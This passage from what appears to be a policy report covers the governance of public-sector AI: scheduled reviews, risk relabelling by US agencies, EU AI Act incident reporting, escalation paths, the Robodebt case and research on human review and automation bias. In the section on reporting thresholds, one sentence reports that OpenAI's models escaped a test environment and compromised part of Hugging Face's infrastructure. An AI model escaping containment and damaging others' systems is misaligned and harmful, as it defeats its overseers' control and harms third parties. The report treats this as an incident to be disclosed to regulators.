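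By that test, the supplier's April update at the benefits agency calls for a review, since the launch figures no longer describe the model. So does the debt team's use of the scores, and probably the new law on lodgers. The unfair flags for people in shared housing would not trigger a review, because the model had that fault from the start. Only monitoring, a complaint or a scheduled review would reveal it.

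Scheduled reviews also catch changes that are too small to trigger an alarm. Suppose a manager lowers the cut-off every month, adding 25 flags each time, and staff reset the normal range after each change. No alarm goes off, but after a year the model flags 1,100 claims a month instead of 800. A reviewer who compares the current system with the one senior staff approved will notice the increase.

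Rules are vaguer about how often to review. Australia's use case owners must revalidate the impact assessment "when required", but the Australian Government's accountability standard sets no interval and does not list the events that require revalidation. Under the standard alone, an agency could set the next review of a high-risk use five years away. American bank regulators expected banks to review each model at least once a year under SR 11-7, but moved to risk-based timing in SR 26-2. Vought also requires a schedule, but *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) points out that each agency decides how often and how deeply to reassess.

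Risk-based timing makes sense for an office with 100 AI uses, most of them trivial. An annual review of a tool that sorts meeting notes wastes time, while a year is too long to wait between reviews of a chatbot that its supplier updates every month. But a mistaken low rating also delays the review that might correct it. A maximum interval for every system, perhaps two years for the low-risk ones, would limit this delay.

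### Colorado drops its annual review

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required private deployers to carry out risk management, impact assessments and annual reviews, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), but the state never implemented it. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. The new law does not require deployers to complete annual impact assessments or maintain risk management programmes, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026).

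The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers automated systems that materially influence decisions on matters such as jobs, loans, housing and public benefits. Deployers must tell people that they use such a system, explain its role within 30 days of an adverse decision, and keep records for three years. They must also let people correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, get a human review. These duties do not require deployers to reconsider whether they should still be using the system.

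Developers, however, must notify deployers of material updates within a reasonable time, and a conscientious owner can treat that notice as a reason to review the system. A fraud model like the benefits agency's may fall outside the Colorado law, because the law's definition of a consequential decision excludes activities relating to fraud prevention technology.

The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by xAI could delay it, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave the January date. Enforcement may be light at first. Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), a submission from the US Chamber of Commerce, says the attorney general's office plans to concentrate on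 "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber, a business lobby, wants a binding grace period instead.

### The US federal deadline

The US government has tried something close to an expiry date on a large scale. M-25-21 gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document seven minimum practices for each high-impact use of AI, and required them to "safely discontinue" any use that fell short. A use is high-impact if the AI's output serves as a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies must presume that detecting fraud against government services is high-impact, so that presumption would apply to an American version of the benefits agency.

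The seven practices are:

1. test the system before deployment;
2. complete an impact assessment and keep it up to date;
3. monitor performance and adverse effects;
4. train the people who operate the system;
5. provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable;
6. give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
7. take feedback from users and the public.

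The impact assessment covers much of what a periodic review should revisit. It compares the expected benefit with existing processes and considers the effects of using AI and of not using it. A colleague who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and one individual must sign to accept the risk. Vought encourages agencies to choose an official accountable for what the AI use achieves, who would be close to an accountable owner.

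Agencies can lawfully skip some of this work. A pilot is exempt if it is small and short, the chief AI officer certifies it, people can opt out where possible, and the agency applies the practices where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice that would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations.

The news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had met the deadline. The table gives the main results from its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

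| Agency | Result around the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; moved four out of deployment |
| Labor | Reported that it had paused or ended any use below the standard; listed one high-impact use |
| NASA | Reported full compliance; its inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review for its one high-impact use |
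| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| Energy | Changed two deployed uses to "not high-impact" |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Changed one use to "not high-impact"; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| General Services Administration | Reported ending no uses; its inventory had no risk ratings |
| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Did not reply or publish an updated inventory |

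Of the agencies that finished, Veterans Affairs had by far the largest task. It answered the questions for each of 90 systems, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams, but the completed fields don't show how good the answers were. The four withdrawals are the best sign that the deadline made an agency reconsider using a system, although FedScoop does not give the reasons for them.

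The duty to stop looks weaker at NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency. Going by their own inventories, each had a high-impact use that did not meet every requirement, and neither had reported stopping it. Agencies had reason to expect the deadline. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that they had been working on similar practices since March 2024, under the previous administration.

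Waivers were rare. FedScoop described one, in which the Energy Department waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department rated the tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver.

Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in July, more than three months late. The department has over 50 high-impact uses at various stages and had by then filled in most of the missing information, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had moved a licence plate tool back to "pilot" without giving a reason, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025, which is hard to describe as a short trial. ICE had also deleted the tool's entries on safeguards, all of which had read "in-progress".

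ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", which it had used since February 2019 to rate, from one to five, how likely noncitizens were to abscond while their cases were pending. The inventory would be much more useful to other owners if it explained why. A review might have found the score inaccurate, unfair or unnecessary, and an agency with a similar model would learn something different from each finding.

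### Relabelling instead of reviewing

Removing a system's high-impact label can be the easiest lawful way to keep it running. An owner who keeps the label must carry out seven practices. A waiver requires a written risk assessment and a decision by the chief AI officer, who must report it to the budget office within 30 days and recertify it every year. For a use that is presumed high-impact, an appropriate official can instead send the chief AI officer a written determination that it does not meet the definition. The agency must publish a summary of the determination but does not have to renew it annually. This difference in effort may be one reason waivers are so rare.

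The innocent explanation is that the first labels were wrong. The Energy Department's two relabelled uses were Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Staff can use a general office assistant all day without basing any important decision on it. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, the government's personnel office, OPM, also found agencies "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard in hiring. A deadline makes people recheck labels they chose in a hurry, so a burst of corrections in April fits either explanation.

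The government-wide totals are inconclusive. Agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025 and rated 12% of them high-impact, compared with roughly 16% in the equivalent categories a year earlier, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Part of the fall comes from NASA, which went from 18 listed uses to 425, largely by including research projects. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be nearly 14%. The definition had also changed. The 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then determined were not are more informative. For many of these, agencies explained that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

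The phrase "principal basis" can be interpreted in different ways. At the benefits agency, a manager could argue that the score is not the principal basis because the caseworker decides whether to stop a payment. But the score alone determines which 800 of 10,000 claimants face a fraud check, and the check itself has consequences. OPM's view is closer to the manager's. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that OPM issued advice in August on AI used to evaluate job applicants. It said such AI is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the supporting data and the reasoning before adopting the result. Anex-Ries objected that a tool that summarises and recommends candidates can greatly affect who gets the job without being subject to the safeguards.

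OPM's argument is reasonable when the official forms an independent view. An agency can't know this without monitoring how officials use the tool, and the lower rating makes that monitoring optional. The owner should have evidence of independent review before lowering the rating. M-25-21 allows a high-impact rating whether or not a person oversees the decision.

The written record can help to distinguish a correction from an evasion. Homeland Security explained one of its downgrades by describing a visa database as an advanced search function whose output was not a principal basis for any decision. That explanation gives outsiders a specific claim to dispute, especially since officers use the database's facial recognition to detect fraud. Customs and Border Protection gave no reason for downgrading a mobile identity tool for travellers, and it erased the risk management entries it had already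 completed. The tool may well deserve its new label, but outsiders have no way to check.

### Who can check the rating

Inside a US agency, the chief AI officer can overrule a low rating at any time, but the officer is also responsible for promoting AI and may not welcome a finding that slows it down. The independent reviewer helps less here, because M-25-21 requires that review as part of the impact assessment, which a system rated as not high-impact does not need.

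An inspector general, the watchdog attached to a US agency, is better placed to disagree. In September 2026 the Small Business Administration's inspector general examined a pilot that looked for fraud in pandemic loans. Managers said the pilot was not high-impact, even though its model could flag loans as fraudulent. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the inspector general thought it was high-impact and also found it missing from the agency's inventory. The agency agreed to improve its process for identifying high-impact uses. As a pilot, the system might have qualified for an exemption anyway, but only if the chief AI officer had certified it.

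The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, can check an agency's whole inventory of AI systems. After examining the Internal Revenue Service's inventory, it recommended a thorough quality check of the entries. Such audits are infrequent, and an auditor who starts from the inventory may miss a system that isn't in it.

Australia has a simpler safeguard. An agency's accountable official must tell the DTA when a use becomes high-risk and when it stops being high-risk. The accountability standard does not give the DTA power to reverse the new rating, but someone outside the agency learns of the change.

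An organisation without an external oversight body can have its internal auditors approve any decision to lower a system's risk rating, and keep the existing safeguards and records in place until they do. Each year, the auditors should also pick some low-rated systems at random and rate them again without seeing the owner's rating. If one in ten low ratings in a large register is wrong, a random sample of 20 has about an 88% chance of including at least one wrong rating.

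## Escalating anomalies and reporting incidents

Escalation means that whoever notices a problem has to report it, within a set time, to someone with the authority to act on it. A yearly audit of risk ratings would come too late to help a claimant whose payment stopped this morning. Escalation works better if the agency has settled the steps in advance.

### From anomaly to serious incident

An anomaly is an unexplained result outside the range the owner expects. If the benefits agency's model flags 65 claims in a day instead of the usual 40, the reason may be a broken data feed or just a large batch of late post. The anomaly becomes an incident when someone finds that the system, or the way staff use it, has harmed people or was about to.

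Official definitions differ on that last part. Under the OECD's 2024 definition, an AI incident must involve actual harm, such as injury, a breach of rights or damage to property, while an event that could plausibly lead to harm is a "hazard". Australia's policy on AI in government uses a version adapted from the OECD's draft. The Australian Government acknowledges that the definition is still under discussion worldwide and lets agencies add their own circumstances. An agency could therefore count near misses, such as a wrong feed that a technician corrects before any payment stops.

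The EU's AI Act reserves "serious incident" for the worst cases. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
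- serious harm to property or the environment.

DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, which industry has criticised. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) summarises the draft guidance that the European Commission published in September 2025 to fill the gaps. Under the draft, a stay in hospital counts as serious harm to health. A breach of fundamental rights counts only if it is serious and affects many people, as when a recruitment tool excludes candidates because of their ethnicity. An incident also qualifies if the AI system contributes to harm indirectly, as when a wrong output leads a doctor to a wrong diagnosis, provided the doctor used the system for its intended purpose or in a foreseeable way.

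### An escalation path for the benefits agency

The thresholds and time limits below are invented, but each step needs something like them.

| Step | Who acts | Trigger | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Any member of staff, or an automatic alert | Anything odd, or more than 60 flags in a day | Same day |
| Sort | Duty analyst | Every report | Two working hours |
| Suspend | Duty analyst or owner | More than 80 flags in a day, or a confirmed fault that affects payments | At once |
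| Tell the supplier | Owner | Any incident that may involve the model | Same day |
| Tell the regulator | Owner, with a lawyer | A possible serious incident | 24 hours |
| Tell claimants | Owner's staff | A fault that affected their claim | Two working days |
| Close | Owner and an internal auditor | Every report | Written reasons within a month |

The analyst who sorts reports mainly needs to find out whether a reported fault is real and whether it is still affecting anyone's money. Caseworkers should report a hunch to the analyst even if no figure has crossed a threshold, because thresholds only cover failures that somebody anticipated.

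Before anyone repairs the fault, technical staff should copy the logs, the feed settings and the fixed set of test claims, and record the model version and the cut-off. Caseworkers' notes and staff messages are also evidence, since they show who knew what and when.

During an incident, people are most likely to argue about the power to suspend. Random checks would let through 268 more improper claims each month, or about 13 each working day, so a day's suspension costs about €9,400. That loss is certain while the harm to claimants is still a suspicion, so it is tempting in a hurried meeting to wait for more evidence.

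Senior managers can decide in advance how much money each person may lose by suspending the model. They might let the duty analyst suspend it for two working days, at a cost of about €19,000, and the owner for ten, at about €94,000. The board would decide on any longer suspension. The analyst can then act late in the day without finding a director, and can cite a written rule if the alarm proves false. An AI agent that acts every few seconds would need an automatic stop, because even the analyst would be too slow.

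### What the AI Act requires

Under Article 26(5) of the Act, as reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, a deployer must suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think that using the system according to the instructions may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the supplier and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such products, without undue delay. If the deployer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

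The duty to suspend covers only danger from use "in accordance with the instructions". In the February failure, the benefits agency sent weekly incomes to a model whose instructions called for monthly ones, so on a literal reading the duty did not apply. An owner should suspend the system anyway, and the agency's own rules should require this. Neither duty requires anyone to tell the people affected, so the agency's rules should require that too.

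The provider has the main duty to report. Article 73, reproduced in the non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, requires it to report a serious incident to the authority in the country where the incident happened. It must report as soon as it has established a causal link, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" became aware of the incident. If a person has died, the limit is 10 days, and suspicion of a causal link is enough. The limit is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", meaning a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states at once.

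Two days is little time to understand a failure, so Article 73 allows an incomplete first report. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. According to Freshfields, the draft guidance's examples of such changes include replacing the components involved, overwriting data and modifying log files. A quick fix could therefore break the law, but suspending the system first removes much of the pressure for one, because the repair can then wait while staff copy the evidence.

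Once notified, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. The provider must cooperate, and under the draft it should answer the authority's questions within 24 hours.

For deployers, the draft also interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours, and it treats a provider that does not answer within 24 hours as unreachable. The provider's obligations under Article 73 then apply to the deployer, with any necessary adaptations. The agency would have to investigate a model it did not build and may not be able to inspect. An emergency contact at the supplier, with a contractual deadline for replying, is therefore more valuable than it might seem when the contract is signed.

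The agency may also struggle to find the right authority. When the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, reviewed progress in summer 2026, only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had fully notified the Commission of their single points of contact for the Act. Notifications from Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain still depended on final national decisions (*The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026).

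This year's amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changes where some providers report serious incidents. For most systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, the provider reports to the Commission's AI Office. An unrelated deployer remains under national supervision, so the two organisations could report the same event to different regulators.

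### Whether these rules apply yet

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2025. The Commission published the draft after that deadline, and FPF found that the final version had still not appeared by late July 2026. The 24-hour rules are therefore the Commission's proposed interpretation and are not binding.

Article 26 will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because it is in a different chapter, which the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not postpone. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists it as already applicable to providers of high-risk AI in certain regulated products.

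But Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, has been postponed. A provider could reasonably argue that it has no high-risk system to report on until Article 6 applies, although relying on that argument after somebody died would be a considerable risk.

The extension to August 2030 for public authorities' older systems covers providers as well as deployers, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The benefits agency and its supplier might therefore not have to report anything until then. The agency can still follow the rules voluntarily, and most of them are sensible.

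### How February could have gone

Suppose the agency has its escalation path in place and both articles apply. The new claim form goes live on Monday 9 February and begins sending weekly incomes. The model flags five times as many claims as usual, but caseworkers can check only about 40 a day. They see the same false mismatch with the tax records and wrongly stop 30 payments a day.

| Time | Event |
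|---|---|
| Mon 9 Feb, 09:00 | The new form goes live |
| 17:00 | The daily count shows 200 flags; caseworkers have wrongly stopped 30 payments |
| 17:10 | The duty analyst suspends use of the scores and phones the owner |
| Tue 10 Feb, 09:30 | The analyst compares 20 log entries with the claim forms and finds weekly incomes in all of them |
| 10:30 | Technical staff copy the logs and feed settings; the owner informs the supplier |
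| 15:00 | The agency restarts all 30 payments and starts phoning the claimants |
| Thu 12 Feb, 11:00 | A social worker reports that one of the 30, who has diabetes, went to hospital on Tuesday after running out of money for food |
| 12:00 | The owner tells the supplier, and then the authority, about a possible serious incident |
| Fri 13 Feb, 12:00 | The supplier has not replied for 24 hours |
| Fri 27 Feb | Last day for the Article 73 report |

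The analyst suspends the scores before anyone knows the cause, which is the main benefit of fixing the threshold in advance. An hourly count would have been better still, because it would have caught the flags passing 80 soon after noon and saved perhaps half of the 30 payments.

Until Thursday, the agency records the fault but nobody has to report it, because a payment that arrives a day late does not normally amount to any of the four outcomes in the Act. The hospital stay makes the incident reportable, even though a caseworker decided to stop the payment. The caseworker opened the claim only because the model had flagged it, and that indirect link is enough under the draft guidance.

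When the supplier fails to reply, the agency takes over the supplier's reporting duties. The safest reading is that the 15 days run from Thursday, when the agency learned of the hospital stay. If the claimant had died, the agency would have had until 22 February to report. The agency can explain this fault without the supplier's help, because the error was in its own feed. After an update like the one in April, it could report that the scores had changed but probably not why.

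Without the escalation path, the agency might have noticed the problem only when it counted February's flags on Monday 2 March. By then, caseworkers would have wrongly stopped about 450 payments, including those to the claimant who was flagged on 12 February and contested the decision eight months later.

### Robodebt

A fast escalation route does little good if the people who receive the warnings do not want to hear them. Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple rule-based automation, not AI, but it is probably the best-documented case of warnings about an automated benefits system not being acted on. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by former judge Catherine Holmes, reported on it in 2023.

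From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared the income people had declared each fortnight while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. If they did not provide payslips or similar evidence, the department could divide the annual figure by 26 and treat the result as their income in every fortnight. A student might earn A$26,000 in six months of work, then spend six months on benefits and correctly declare no earnings. Averaging would give A$1,000 for every fortnight, so the student would seem to have hidden income in 13 fortnights and would receive a demand for repayment.

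Staff saw the problem before the scheme began. In late 2014 a lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with the law. Early in 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, was briefed that the scheme might need new legislation. But the proposal that went to Cabinet indicated that no new legislation was needed, and did not mention averaging. Holmes found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejects.

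More warnings came once the debts went out. In early 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of Human Services about the errors staff were seeing, but the scheme continued. That March, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefits appeals, ruled that averaged tax data alone could not prove a debt. An appeal would have tested the point in a higher forum, but the department did not appeal and kept using averaging for everyone else. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services draft advice that the practice was unlawful, but the department never had the advice finalised.

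The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after advice from its Solicitor-General. The Federal Court later put the unlawful debts raised against some 433,000 people at about A$1.76 billion.

Holmes criticised officials for taking so little interest in whether the scheme was legal and for going so far to please ministers who wanted savings. Many people noticed the fault, but their warnings stopped with people who had a reason not to pass them on and who could leave them unanswered or leave legal advice in draft. Naming an accountable owner would not have solved this if the owner had also wanted the savings.

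Two rules might have helped. The first would automatically send any warning without a written answer by its deadline to someone outside the programme, such as internal audit. The second would open an incident after an adverse legal opinion or a lost appeal about the method, even if the monthly figures looked normal. Robodebt's software did what its designers intended, so a check for unusual outputs could easily have missed the problem. Outside scrutiny can still fail if officials mislead the reviewer, as Holmes found they did when the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017.

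### Too many reports or too few

The agency should set a low threshold for internal reports and make them easy to file, accepting that most will come to nothing. The usual objection is that staff will report trivia and the analyst will stop reading it, but the workload inside the agency is fairly small. If staff send 20 reports a month and each takes an hour to sort, the analyst spends half a week on them. Catching one fault like February's a day earlier saves 30 households from losing a payment.

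Reporting to a regulator takes more work for both the reporter and the regulator. One event can require several reports, since a personal data breach has its own notification rules under EU privacy law. The AI Act limits some of this duplication. If a provider of certain high-risk systems already reports incidents under an equivalent EU law, it has to report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73. The draft guidance also excludes one-off rights violations, so that authorities do not receive large numbers of individual complaints.

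That filter has a weakness, because January's 200 mistaken flags would look like isolated errors until somebody added them up. Even then, it is uncertain whether the failure would be reportable, because EU law does not protect people in shared housing as such. The agency can assess this only if it has recorded the small cases.

The legal categories can also miss events that regulators would want to hear about. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed this to the public and to the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act made this incident reportable but may not cover future ones.

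When an owner is unsure whether an incident is serious, it is safer to report it. An incomplete first report takes an afternoon to write, but a delay can leave other agencies using the same faulty model for weeks. Owners will still hesitate if a report counts against them, especially if they could be fined personally. Their managers can reduce that fear by judging them on how quickly they report and deal with faults, and by asking why a busy system has produced no reports all year.

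## Human review of AI decisions and how an owner enforces it

In human review, a person checks a single AI output, as when a caseworker checks a flagged claim. At the benefits agency, 500 of the 800 people the model flags each month have claimed correctly, and the caseworker is usually the last person who can notice this before the agency stops a payment. The owner has to make sure these checks work but does not carry them out.

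A review is meaningful if the reviewer could realistically reach a different answer from the system's. That depends on five conditions:

| Condition | At the benefits agency | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The caseworker sees the evidence behind the flag and can phone the claimant | The screen shows a score and little else |
| Competence | The caseworker knows the benefit rules and the model's usual mistakes | New staff have never seen an example of a wrong flag |
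| Time | The caseworker can read the whole file | The daily target allows a few minutes a case |
| Authority | The caseworker can pay a flagged claim | Paying needs a manager's signature, but stopping the payment does not |
| No penalty | Disagreeing with the model does not affect anyone's appraisal | Managers rank staff by cases closed or money saved |

Most of these conditions depend on how the employer organises the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes this "work design" as an overlooked part of oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases where the system is known to be wrong, and making sure that overriding it does not hurt their careers when managers measure throughput.

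Some of the information needed to oversee an AI system is outside the control of the organisation using it. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues worked with a bank on a recruitment system built on another company's language model. They warn that an organisation can struggle to oversee such a system if the model's supplier doesn't disclose enough about it.

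More information about the model does not always help reviewers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes showing reviewers the system's confidence and the main reasons for its output, while the Department for Work and Pensions hides even the risk score from its staff. A possible compromise is to let the caseworker read the file and record a provisional decision before seeing why the model flagged the claim.

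### What EU law requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to enable reviewers, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Reviewers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on an automated system's output.

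The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum on the grounds that two checks would be disproportionate.

Article 26(2) of the AI Act, in the AI Act Service Desk's text, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. It does not mention giving them time or protecting them from penalties. A regulator could reasonably treat both as part of "support", but an owner should write them into the agency's own rules in case the regulator does not.

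*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on developers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. In the agency's case, the supplier could put a warning about over-reliance on every screen, but only the agency can change a target that leaves caseworkers no time to heed it. The awareness requirement is also hard to enforce, because a reviewer can be aware of the bias and still follow a wrong score.

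Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", because it does not change what the system is for (quoted in the legal blog Data Protection Report, 2026). The kind of involvement may still help a developer show that a system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, which can qualify for an exemption. By contrast, the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) treats independent review as a reason not to rate a hiring tool high-impact.

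These parts of the AI Act will not apply before December 2027, but Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It bars decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Stopping a benefit payment would almost certainly have such an effect.

Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

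In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an organisation to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having someone approve every output. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored how likely people were to repay their debts, and a bank refused a loan to one of the people it had scored. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The national court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was low.

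The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise, it reasoned, there would be a gap in people's legal protection, because the bank would often be unable to explain a score it had not calculated. The case concerned a score passed to another company, but the reasoning could well extend to a score that an organisation produces for its own staff. An agency whose caseworkers uphold nearly every flag would then struggle to show that the caseworkers, rather than the model, make the decisions.

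In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber argued that a specialist team in Kraków had examined the cases, which a lower court had accepted in 2021. The appeal court found that Uber had not shown the team's involvement to be much more than symbolic. Uber had not spoken to the drivers in person before deciding, and it had not explained the staff's qualifications or level of knowledge. To pass this test, an owner needs records of who reviewed each case, what training they had and what they looked at.

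In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for having no human review of automated decisions to block drivers. Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings with a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) places the conduct between 2018 and 2022. Uber is appealing and says that people are now involved in these decisions, according to Hennis's *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (2026).

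Hennis, who writes for a training company, points out that the GDPR duty applies to the organisation that makes the decision about the person. The benefits agency can therefore ask its supplier to test and document the model, but it cannot satisfy Article 22 by relying on the supplier's documents.

### Whether reviewers catch errors

All these rules assume that a suitable person can catch an AI system's mistakes. Ben Green challenged that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 such policies. He concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies require, so the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit the justification and evidence to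 public review before launch.

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group received correct advice on every case, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three. The average diagnostic score was about 85% with correct advice and 73% with the errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, so training alone did not protect them from being misled. However, the sample was small, and it is easier to accept advice without checking it on a written case than when treating a patient.

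For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. People chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates when they had no AI or an unbiased one. When the recommendations were severely biased, people followed them up to about 90% of the time. A reviewer at the benefits agency could likewise pass on the model's bias against people in shared housing.

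The effort it takes to disagree also affects reviewers' decisions. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in a labelling task. Those who had to correct each suggestion they marked as wrong were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. If caseworkers must write a paragraph to override a suggestion but can agree with one click, they have a reason to agree. The agency still needs the reasons for overrides, so the owner could ask for a one-sentence explanation of every decision, including agreements.

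Giving reviewers more help does not reliably improve their judgments. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers from an AI they knew was usually but not always right. No form of help tested gave an overall advantage. In one study, seeing arguments for both possible answers helped people when the AI was wrong. In the other, people who searched the internet became more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

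Human review sometimes works in practice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where some of the risk scores shown to call workers were wrong because of a technical fault. The workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even though they needed a supervisor's approval for an override. They could do this partly because they had heard the caller and could look up the family's records.

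The largest studies come from breast screening. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to a process in which AI sorted the scans, sent most of them to one radiologist and marked suspicious areas. In the final results, published in January 2026, the AI-supported process caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, with the same rate of correct all-clears. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The trial compared the whole process with doctors working without AI, so it does not show how often the radiologists corrected the AI.

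Having a doctor form a view before the software checks it can help, as a German breast-screening study shows. Eisemann and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 463,094 women. If a radiologist judged a scan normal but the AI classified it as highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. These alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, although the radiologists chose when to use the AI, which weakens the comparison.

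*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) helps to reconcile these findings. Across 106 experiments, people working with AI did somewhat worse on average than the better of the two alone (an effect size of −0.23, usually considered small). Combining them tended to help when the people alone were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. *Confirmation bias* also reanalysed earlier, more hopeful results and found that they probably depended on people knowing things the AI did not.

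In the February failure, caseworkers saw the same false income mismatch that had misled the model, so they had little chance of catching the error. A payslip or a phone call to the claimant would have given them information the model lacked. When caseworkers have only the model's inputs, the owner should expect their review to catch very little.

Reviewers' competence can also decline after launch. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they performed without AI afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. Regular practice on cases without AI seems an easy precaution, and the agency's random sample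 of unflagged claims already provides some.

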